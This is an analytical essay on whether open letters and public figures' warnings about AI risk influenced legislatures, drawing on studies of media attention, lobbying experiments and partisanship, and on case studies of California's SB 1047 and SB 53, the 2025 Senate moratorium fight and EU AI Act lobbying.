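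One person did all the labelling, and the documents came mainly from the executive branch, so their content may differ from what legislators were discussing. The two studies are also not independent of each other. Schiff's doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), presents the main findings of both.

Still, it is useful to compare these neglected warnings with those of 2023. Musk warned about AI in both periods. His earlier warnings barely appeared in federal documents, but in 2023 Congress held a series of hearings, and his fame can't explain the difference. More scientists and company heads backed the later statements, which may have helped, but by then millions of people had also used ChatGPT.

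### Opinion pages in Sweden

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked who was leading the AI debate in Sweden, where political parties traditionally shape opinion. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, only 74 were mainly about it. Three researchers recorded whether each piece centred on short-term risks, long-term or existential risks, or no risk.

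| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15* |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4* |
| NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10* |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14* |

*These totals are as published and do not match the sums of their rows.

Academics wrote more than twice as many pieces as politicians, and no politician made long-term risk the main argument. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, not a political one, is steering the debate. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 74 articles. Politicians can speak in parliament or put out a press release, so they have less need of the opinion pages, and editors may prefer professors on a technical subject. The study shows who was writing about AI, but it did not measure public opinion or what parliament discussed, so it cannot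 show whether anyone followed the writers' lead.

The number of Swedish articles began to climb in January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and about two months before the pause letter. Most of the growth was in articles about short-term risks, whereas that year's letters are best known for warning about long-term ones. Sweden would have been a likely place for the pause letter to transform the debate, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated it, is Swedish and a familiar expert in the country's media.

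### After the letters of 2023

News coverage of AI rose steeply in the English-speaking world too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

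The share of sentences about AI that used the language of warning was also up to three times as high after the release. Two of the researchers read 400 sentences containing words related to danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to threats from AI also roughly doubled.

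The letters explain little of the overall increase, which began around the end of November, four months before the pause letter. The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, one day before the data end, so it could hardly have affected the data. The pause letter could have contributed to the warnings in the last two months, but Ryazanov and colleagues compared the two halves of the year as wholes and did not try to separate the letter's effect.

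The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI, which links the increase to the arrival of generative AI tools. State legislatures also became busier. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites counts of bills aimed at private companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the following year's edition give the numbers of AI laws that states passed.

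| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles about AI per month, 18 sites | 132 (June to November 2022) | 842 (December 2022 to May 2023) | Ryazanov and colleagues |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
| State AI bills aimed at private companies | 86 (2023) | 589 (2025) | IAPP |
| State AI laws passed | 49 (2023) | 150 (2025) | Stanford HAI (2023), Stanford HAI (2025) |

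These yearly totals are equally consistent with the claim that the letters put AI on the agenda and the claim that ChatGPT would have put it there without them. The growth in state bills is especially weak evidence of the letters' influence, since most of it came at least a year after them, when AI products were also spreading through offices and schools.

The extinction statement cannot have prompted Altman's Senate hearing, because he testified on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement was released. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, and newspapers covered the pause letter about two weeks later. Either could have prompted the hearing, but a committee that wanted to understand ChatGPT would have invited the head of OpenAI even without the letter.

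The letters and the products were not entirely separate causes, though, because the pause letter was a response to the new models. Some of GPT-4's effect on Congress may have come through the letter, which gave senators a list of worried scientists to quote and invite. Two of them, Bengio and Russell, testified that July. None of these studies estimates what Congress would have done without the letter. Daily counts of new hearings and requests to witnesses would help, particularly if they jumped just after the letter and had not already started rising when GPT-4 was released.

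Most likely, the products drew most of the attention and the letters influenced what some of it was about. Baumgartner and Jones would also look at who gained access to Congress. According to Stanford HAI, between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of AI witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, the share of a mixed group that includes civil society rose from 26% to 38%, and academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Access did widen, but companies gained far more from this than the professors who had signed the letters.

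### From attention to the decision agenda

A legislature can discuss a subject for years without coming close to a decision. Its *decision agenda* is the short list of proposals it is about to act on. According to Signé, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided Kingdon's window into two to explain why so many issues never reach that list. In the *agenda window*, a recognised problem and an idea for solving it come together in a proposal. In the *decision window*, supporters have to find enough votes for the proposal and get it past anyone who can veto it. The researcher Øvald later revised this account, arguing that the first window often yields only a commitment to act, with the bargaining over what to do still to come.

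Statements by public figures are much better suited to the first window. A letter can help make a problem respectable, but its signatories rarely take part when legislators negotiate the clauses of a bill. Much can change at that stage. Texas's 2025 AI law began as one of the most comprehensive proposals in the country, but legislators had removed most of the duties on private companies by the time it passed, according to Stanford HAI.

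Members of Congress introduced a growing number of AI bills, but few had become law by the end of 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and made fewer restrictions on the industry its official policy. Scientists could still warn about AI and senators could still draft bills, but a bill to restrict AI companies would now need the signature of a president who wanted fewer restrictions.

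California's law on companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner, met more of the conditions Kingdon thought necessary. The bill was already before the state legislature in August 2025, when lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of such products after a teenager's widely reported suicide. It required operators to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to have procedures for users who mention suicide. The governor signed it in October. The bill might have passed without the publicity, but it had an identifiable victim, a specific remedy and a legislature willing to act, none of which the 2023 letters had when they came out.

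More attention to AI can also help opponents of regulation get their own proposals onto the decision agenda. In summer 2025, the US Senate had to decide whether to keep a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a major spending bill. It removed the ban on 1 July, but the proposal had come much closer to becoming law than a pause in AI development ever had.

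## What makes individual legislators respond

A bill that reaches the decision agenda still needs individual legislators to vote for it. A Republican state senator might be undecided about a bill that would make AI companies publish their safety tests. A public figure could influence her in four ways.

- **Information.** A scientist explains what the tests can detect. The senator didn't know this, and now thinks the bill would work.
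- **Political cover.** She already likes the bill but worries that her voters will think she has sided with the Democrats. A well-known conservative endorses it, and she can point to him.
- **Fear of voters or donors.** A talk-show host urges listeners to phone her office, or a billionaire threatens to pay for a challenger in her next primary.
- **Cues from leaders or colleagues.** She has forty bills to vote on that week and no time to read this one, so she follows her party's leader or the colleague who knows most about technology.

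Information probably matters most to legislators who know little about AI, political cover to those who already agree in private, and fear to those who could lose their seats. A famous person can supply these three directly, but usually has to persuade someone inside the legislature to supply the fourth.

### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

Daniel Schiff, who ran the Twitter study of Congress, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested the information route in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two controls only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one version emphasised economic and technological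 competition and the other emphasised ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control emails, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The emails about ethics did as well as those about economics with legislators of both parties. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

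Those percentages are relative to the control group, and neither the study's abstract nor its authors' summary gives the share of control offices that engaged. How many more offices engaged because of the story depends on that base rate. With about 2,400 offices in each group, a base rate of 3% would mean 72 engaged offices in the control group and about 96 in the story group, while a base rate of 15% would mean 360 and about 482. A low base rate seems more likely, since only about 2% of the same offices answered a survey the researchers sent in a follow-up campaign, although a survey takes more effort than a click.

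Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked the link, and a legislator can read a fact sheet in order to argue against it. Part of the effect may be that a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click than a link to a think tank's home page.

A think tank's email also differs from a famous person's appeal. Few legislators would have had strong feelings about the sender, who contacted them privately and asked only for an hour of their time. When Obama or Musk calls for a law, legislators hear about it in the news, and their existing opinion of the speaker might make them pay more attention or dismiss the message at once. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a good story gets about as much of a legislator's attention as expert facts do, so a bereaved parent may get as good a hearing as a professor. Researchers at Penn State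 similarly found that policymakers were more likely to engage with emails about substance use when the sender described personal experience of it.

### The same briefing from two people

The best experiments on whether outsiders change legislators' positions are about subjects other than AI. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four of them, carried out in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

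The first experiment, in the lower house of a Southern state, covered 16 bills, some of them costly, to help veterans. An advocate briefed some legislators in person, a member of the legislature's staff briefed others with the same information, and a control group got no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators and had interviewed some of them on his public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely than the control group to cosponsor the bills. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points. The raw gap was more than 10 points, but it was inflated because the staffer had by chance been assigned two bills that were popular anyway.

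The size of that effect is uncertain because only 29 legislators were assigned to the staffer. But an earlier experiment with the same staffer found a similar effect. Zelizer reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%, or about 5 percentage points.

In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed nearly all the legislators in a Northeastern state and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. Including research with the request made no detectable difference, even when the lobbyist repeated it a year later. In the last experiment, no legislator tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had written to them.

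Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates. If so, how a famous scientist delivers her advice may matter more than her fame. A scientist who speaks for a campaign group is in roughly the same position as an advocate. If a committee's staff ask her to check a draft and then brief members themselves, her knowledge reaches legislators through people they trust more.

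These experiments tested lobbying after the bills were already written. Lobbyists may have more influence over which bills get written, or over a few powerful committee members. Other research that Camp and colleagues cite suggests that where lobbying happens and who does it matter too. In one experiment, lobbying legislators' staff changed the legislators' public positions, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol. In another, a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents influenced them.

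None of these experiments tested an appeal from a celebrity or a world-famous expert, and none measured whether a legislator changed position on AI. Schiff and Schiff studied AI but measured only engagement. Camp and his co-authors measured legislators' positions on veterans and universities. The claim that a letter from Nobel laureates changes legislators' minds about AI is therefore an extrapolation from evidence on other messengers or other subjects.

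### Trusted colleagues, voters and donors

Legislators also learn from each other. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports two field experiments in a state legislature showing that positions can spread from one member to another. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes other research, on legislators who moved to a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects, presumably because the new members now knew more about those subjects.

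A statement that persuades one respected member may affect more votes than one that mildly impresses fifty. Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement, has a computer science degree and is the sort of member colleagues might ask about AI. But if his allies changed their minds, the statement's influence would be easy to miss, because they would credit Lieu instead.

Public figures seem less likely to influence legislators by persuading voters. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with opinion in their districts. The legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Their own ideology explained their votes best, followed by their constituents' opinions. Matsusaka found no reliable sign that legislators followed their districts more closely when elections were competitive or the media paid more attention. Voters seem to get the laws they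 want mainly by electing people who already agree with them, so a celebrity who increased support for AI regulation in a competitive district might not change the legislator's vote.

If ideology drives most votes, an endorsement from a well-known conservative can give political cover to a legislator who already leans towards the bill, but probably not to one who thinks governments should leave companies alone. Threats from donors could still matter, because money can help decide who gets elected. None of these studies tests that for AI.

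### Whose priorities state legislators follow

Before legislators take a position, they have to notice the issue. *Bottom Up?* (2026) examines whether state legislators take their priorities from people in their own state or from national politics. It uses more than 122 million Twitter messages sent in 2018 and 2021 by state legislators, members of Congress, news outlets and the public. The study uses a trained program to identify each message's topic, then time-series methods to see how state legislators' attention changed relative to the other groups'. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics describes the results in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025).

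| Whose attention | Influence on state legislators' attention |
|---|---|
| The public in their state, especially engaged partisans | Strong |
| Members of Congress | Strong |
| Local and regional media | Moderate |
| Presidents Trump and Biden | Not substantial |
| National media such as CNN and Fox News | Not substantial |

Neither Trump nor Biden had much effect on what state legislators talked about, even though a sitting president gets more coverage than any signatory of an open letter. A former president's statement on AI seems unlikely to have more direct influence. It could still work indirectly, if members of Congress or committed party supporters take it up and state legislators follow them. That would fit *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), which found that members of Congress respond more to their own supporters than to the general public.

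The study covers policy topics in general, so its findings may not hold for a subject as new as AI. Presidents also comment on so many subjects that one more comment may not stand out, whereas a comment from a scientist who rarely speaks about politics might surprise people.

National attention can discourage states from acting. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* describes research by McCann, Shipan and Volden, who found that debate in Washington made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbyists less likely to pass their own reforms. The researchers suggest that legislators in these states may have hoped Congress would deal with the problem. If the same is true of AI regulation, a letter that prompts hearings in Washington could delay laws in the states with the least capacity to write them.

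### How votes on AI bills became partisan

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how legislators vote on AI in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024). They identified 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and analysed more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 final roll calls. They separated bills that protect people from AI, for example by restricting discriminatory algorithms, from the rest, which mostly promoted economic development.

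On the protective bills, the estimated probability of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, after allowing for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference. Members of the committee responsible for a protective bill were more likely to support it. This fits the idea that legislators who know a bill well are easier to persuade, but members may also have joined the committee because they cared about the subject.

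A gap of 16 points is modest by American standards, but it probably understates the disagreement. Party leaders rarely schedule a final vote on a bill they expect to lose, so the most divisive bills tend to die before a recorded vote. For example, a Republican's opposition to licences for AI models would not appear in the data if no licensing bill reached the floor.

Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes grew more partisan over the period, and by 2022 were more partisan than the average vote. This finding is less secure than the 16-point gap, which doesn't depend on their measure of partisanship. The formula printed in their footnote subtracts one party's unity from the other's. If every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, both parties are perfectly united and the score is zero, the same as for a unanimous vote. Either the formula contains a misprint or the measure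 doesn't count the clearest party-line votes as partisan.

*How new issues become polarized* helps explain why some AI bills divided the parties and others did not. The paper, by Robin Jacobson and two co-authors named Schiff, combines a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of AI laws in three states. In the survey, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked how to regulate it, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation. The parties therefore agreed more on the need for action than on what form it should take.

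In the case studies too, bills tended to divide the parties when they touched on an existing dispute, especially over race, or put heavier duties on business. In 2019, Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature unanimously passed a law requiring transparency about the software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that year that employers should tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. Two years later, some Illinois Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.

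The witnesses also differed between two Colorado bills. The state passed a law on AI in insurance on a party-line vote in 2021. Insurers were on one side and consumer and civil rights groups on the other, and no academic testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and it won some Republican votes.

The researchers see this as a sign that academics can help keep an issue bipartisan, but other differences between the two bills could explain the result. The second bill regulated public bodies instead of private companies, and only two witnesses opposed it. A representative of the state's police chiefs also wanted a pause in buying the technology, which would have given Republicans worried about looking soft on crime more political cover than a professor's support.

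The survey gives somewhat better support for the role of academics. Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions both parties put academics and think tanks second on average. Legislators from both parties may therefore listen to a scientist on a specific question, while Republicans are likely to be more receptive than Democrats to a company head. The list had no category for former presidents or celebrities.

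Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part in the survey. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill. They also overlap with the votes that Parinandi and his co-authors counted, so the two studies are not fully independent. Both studies' evidence ends in 2022, which is old for this subject. Parinandi called his data "already dated" in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). He thought both parties had come to see AI mainly as a source of investment, which was making Democrats more hesitant to regulate it.

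### When an endorsement costs votes

A prominent partisan's endorsement changes what a vote on a bill appears to mean. If a Democratic former president champions an AI safety bill, a Republican's vote for it can look like support for him rather than a position on AI, and a primary opponent can describe it that way. Voting against the bill becomes harder for a Democrat because it can look like opposition to the former president. Party cues influence voters, though often modestly, so legislators have some reason to expect their supporters to notice.

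Whether the former president's endorsement helps a bill depends on how many votes the bill needs. Suppose that 44 Democrats and 18 Republicans support a bill in a hypothetical chamber of 52 Democrats and 48 Republicans. After the endorsement, six more Democrats support the bill and nine Republicans withdraw their support, so its total falls from 62 votes to 59.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Total |
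|---|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement | 44 | 18 | 62 |
| After the endorsement | 50 | 9 | 59 |

In the US Senate, where a bill normally needs 60 votes, the endorsement causes the bill to fail. In a state chamber where it needs only 51, the bill passes with or without the endorsement. An endorsement of this kind is most useful when the speaker's own party has enough seats to pass the bill alone and a few of its members are wavering.

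A former president who wants a bill to pass a divided legislature might therefore do better to phone wavering members of his own party than to issue a statement. But if a prominent Republican publicly backs a bill that Democrats wrote, Republican legislators can support it at less political risk, and Democrats have little reason to abandon it unless they suspect that it has become too weak.

While an issue is still bipartisan, a famous partisan who endorses a measure risks driving away its many supporters in the other party. Once the parties have split over the issue, few of those supporters remain, and the endorsement mainly helps keep the speaker's own party together.

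## Bills with prominent backers and opponents

A bill with enough support among legislators can still fail if a governor vetoes it or one chamber never votes on it. Testing the last premise, that public calls change what legislatures enact, therefore requires following bills to their outcome.

Researchers who study single cases often use *process tracing*. They list the steps that a causal claim implies and look for evidence of each one. For example, the claim that a letter from scientists saved a clause in a bill implies that someone was trying to delete the clause before the letter came out, and that the people who kept it knew about the letter. If nobody threatened the clause, the claim is wrong, even if many legislators quoted the letter.

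### The scientists' letter of 1974

The best-known precedent for the AI letters is a July 1974 open letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. In the early 1970s, some of the researchers who made it worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. In the letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued them in the summer of 1976.

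No federal law followed, although Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 bills on the subject between the guidelines and the end of 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy also sponsored a bill to create a national commission for biology like the one that regulated atomic energy. It died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Maryland, New York and several towns passed their own rules.

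Berg and his co-signatories got the pause and the conference they asked for. They were asking fellow scientists, and the NIH could later enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. The 2023 pause letter made a similar request to companies that were competing for customers and did not depend on a public funder.

Some of the 1974 signatories later opposed legislation. Stanley Cohen, whose university was patenting the technique, became heavily involved in fighting legislation, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. James Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any law, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. But Congress might have passed nothing even without their opposition. Spivak and colleagues suggest there was little demand for regulation, and that by 1978 scientists were already using the technique to make human insulin.

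### SB 1047 and its famous supporters

California came much closer to a law in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have held the developers liable for serious harm.

On 7 August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both chambers of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned against removing its basic measures. The letter was far more useful to a legislator than the 2023 statements that some of the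 same people had signed, because it named a bill, went to three people who could decide its fate, and included answers to specific objections. For example, the professors answered the worry that start-ups would leave California by saying that hardly any could afford a $100 million model.

Eight days later Wiener narrowed the bill anyway. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored it, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a proposed agency and the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A few changes made the bill stricter, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and allowing penalties for auditors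 who misrepresented information.

Many of the amendments Wiener adopted followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. On 21 August the company wrote to Newsom that complying with the amended bill was probably feasible. Anthropic's influence on the text is therefore fairly easy to trace. The professors may have prevented deeper cuts, but there is no comparable evidence that they did.

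After the legislature passed the bill, the campaign turned to Newsom. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company, xAI. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including the actors Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal, signed a letter in favour. Hinton and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a separate statement of support. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that September.

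OpenAI, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Several prominent Democrats also opposed it, including San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and California representatives Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. KQED reported that Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter. Their opposition made it easier for Newsom, also a Democrat, to defend a veto within his party.

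Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had told a reporter that bills like this one depend on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The comment was offhand, and Newsom did not say who had called, but taken literally it means that one well-timed phone call counts for more than a letter with 125 signatures.

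### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones caused harm. He also objected that it applied strict standards to those large models even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. Wiener's office replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

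SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, casts some doubt on these reasons. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they don't depend on where anyone uses the model. If size and setting had decided the veto, one would expect Newsom to have vetoed SB 53 too.

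A more likely explanation is that SB 1047 could hold companies liable for failing to prevent harm, while SB 53 mostly makes them disclose what they are doing. Newsom's position can still be consistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers only light duties. SB 53 also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, which partly addresses his concern about a fast-changing technology.

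| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Removed before passage |
| Civil penalties | For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for noncompliance |
| AI companies | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic was cautiously favourable | Anthropic endorsed it |
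| Outcome | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |

### What the expert group added

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design workable rules to replace the bill. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li was one of the best-known academic critics of SB 1047 and had opposed it in Fortune the month before.

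The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own safeguards but disclose enough for outsiders to check them. Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines in July.

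The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also credits the report, and includes a statement from the group's three leaders that the law moves towards the group's principles. Newsom had appointed the group, so he had a reason to exaggerate its importance, but the dates and the committee's analysis also support a link between the report and the law. The group gave him a version of regulation that he had in effect asked for, so it was awkward for him to veto it.

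Even this bill became weaker in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used only internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state.

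The committee analysed a text of SB 53 dated 5 September 2025. Three days later, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, so its endorsement can't have caused the earlier cuts by legislators. Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53 with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". But it wanted the law to require more detail about safety tests, an unusual request from a company that would have to supply it. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three more would support it only with changes.

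SB 1047 failed despite having more famous supporters than the weaker bill that passed the next year, so it is hard to argue that celebrity support was decisive. The campaign for SB 1047 may have made a plain veto embarrassing, so that Newsom had to promise something in its place. In his message to the state senate, he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, which fits this explanation. But the legislature had already passed SB 1047, and the bill's author would probably have introduced another one even if no actors had signed a letter.

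### The attempt to ban state AI laws

While Wiener was working on SB 53, Congress considered a measure that could have blocked it. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The companies and officials who wanted the ban opposed state regulation, but they needed a new law to block it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
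|---|---|
| Early May | Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, says at a hearing that he plans to prevent states from overregulating AI |
| Mid-May | 40 state attorneys general ask Congress to drop the ban |
| 22 May | The House passes the spending bill with the ban in it |
| Early June | State legislators from all 50 states write against the ban; Dario Amodei opposes it in The New York Times |
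| 5 June | Cruz's committee publishes a version that ties the ban to $500 million of federal money for internet access |
| Late June | 17 Republican governors ask the Senate to remove the ban |
| 28–29 June | Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agree on a weaker version |
| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the deal and joins Democrats to remove the ban altogether |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the ban by 99 votes to 1 |

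Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. But Amodei thought ten years was too long for a technology changing so quickly. The heads of AI companies were therefore divided on this bill, as they had been on SB 1047.

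Under the weekend compromise, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws, such as those protecting children or limiting deepfakes (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). Blackburn had argued that the original text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Her change of position on 30 June ended the deal, but the public record doesn't show which objection or which caller persuaded her.

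The 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban overstates how many senators opposed it. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost, and the only senator to vote the other way was Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole spending bill, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The fight was over those four votes, and once they were lost, other Republicans had little reason to go on record in favour of an unpopular measure.

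Republican governors were unusually useful allies for those few Republican senators. The governors had their own states' laws to protect, so they weren't simply following an interest group, and their support made it politically safer for Republican senators to oppose a measure that the White House's technology advisers backed. Cruz later blamed the defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican state officials who had opposed him.

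The senators may not have needed persuading, though. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), the Republicans who objected thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. A senator whose state stood to lose both could have opposed the ban for those reasons alone, without any appeal from the governors, the attorneys general or Amodei.

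### Cédric O and the dispute over foundation models

The public figures who spoke out on the European Union's AI Act had much closer access to the people deciding it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose binding duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. The member states' governments had to agree before the duties could become law. OpenAI had already lobbied over the Act in 2022, but European companies led the next phase of lobbying.

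As France's minister for digital affairs, Cédric O wanted stricter AI rules than those of the United States, and told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". He left office in 2022, and a year later he was a co-founder of and lobbyist for Mistral AI, a new French developer of AI models. He also helped to start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, which warned that the EU's AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

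Most of the detail comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Mistral had 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. They also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. A founder of another French start-up who was at the dinner wrote that the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. The founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met the entire German cabinet at a retreat that August. His company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November.

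Both companies asked that the Act regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves. In November 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to a programming language in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that governments ban malicious software but do not regulate the languages it is written in. France, Germany and Italy adopted much of this position and resisted binding rules for the models.

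EU governments adopt most laws by a qualified majority, which four countries can block if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have well over 40%, so they needed only one more country. A start-up that persuaded the French and German governments was therefore close to being able to stop the law.

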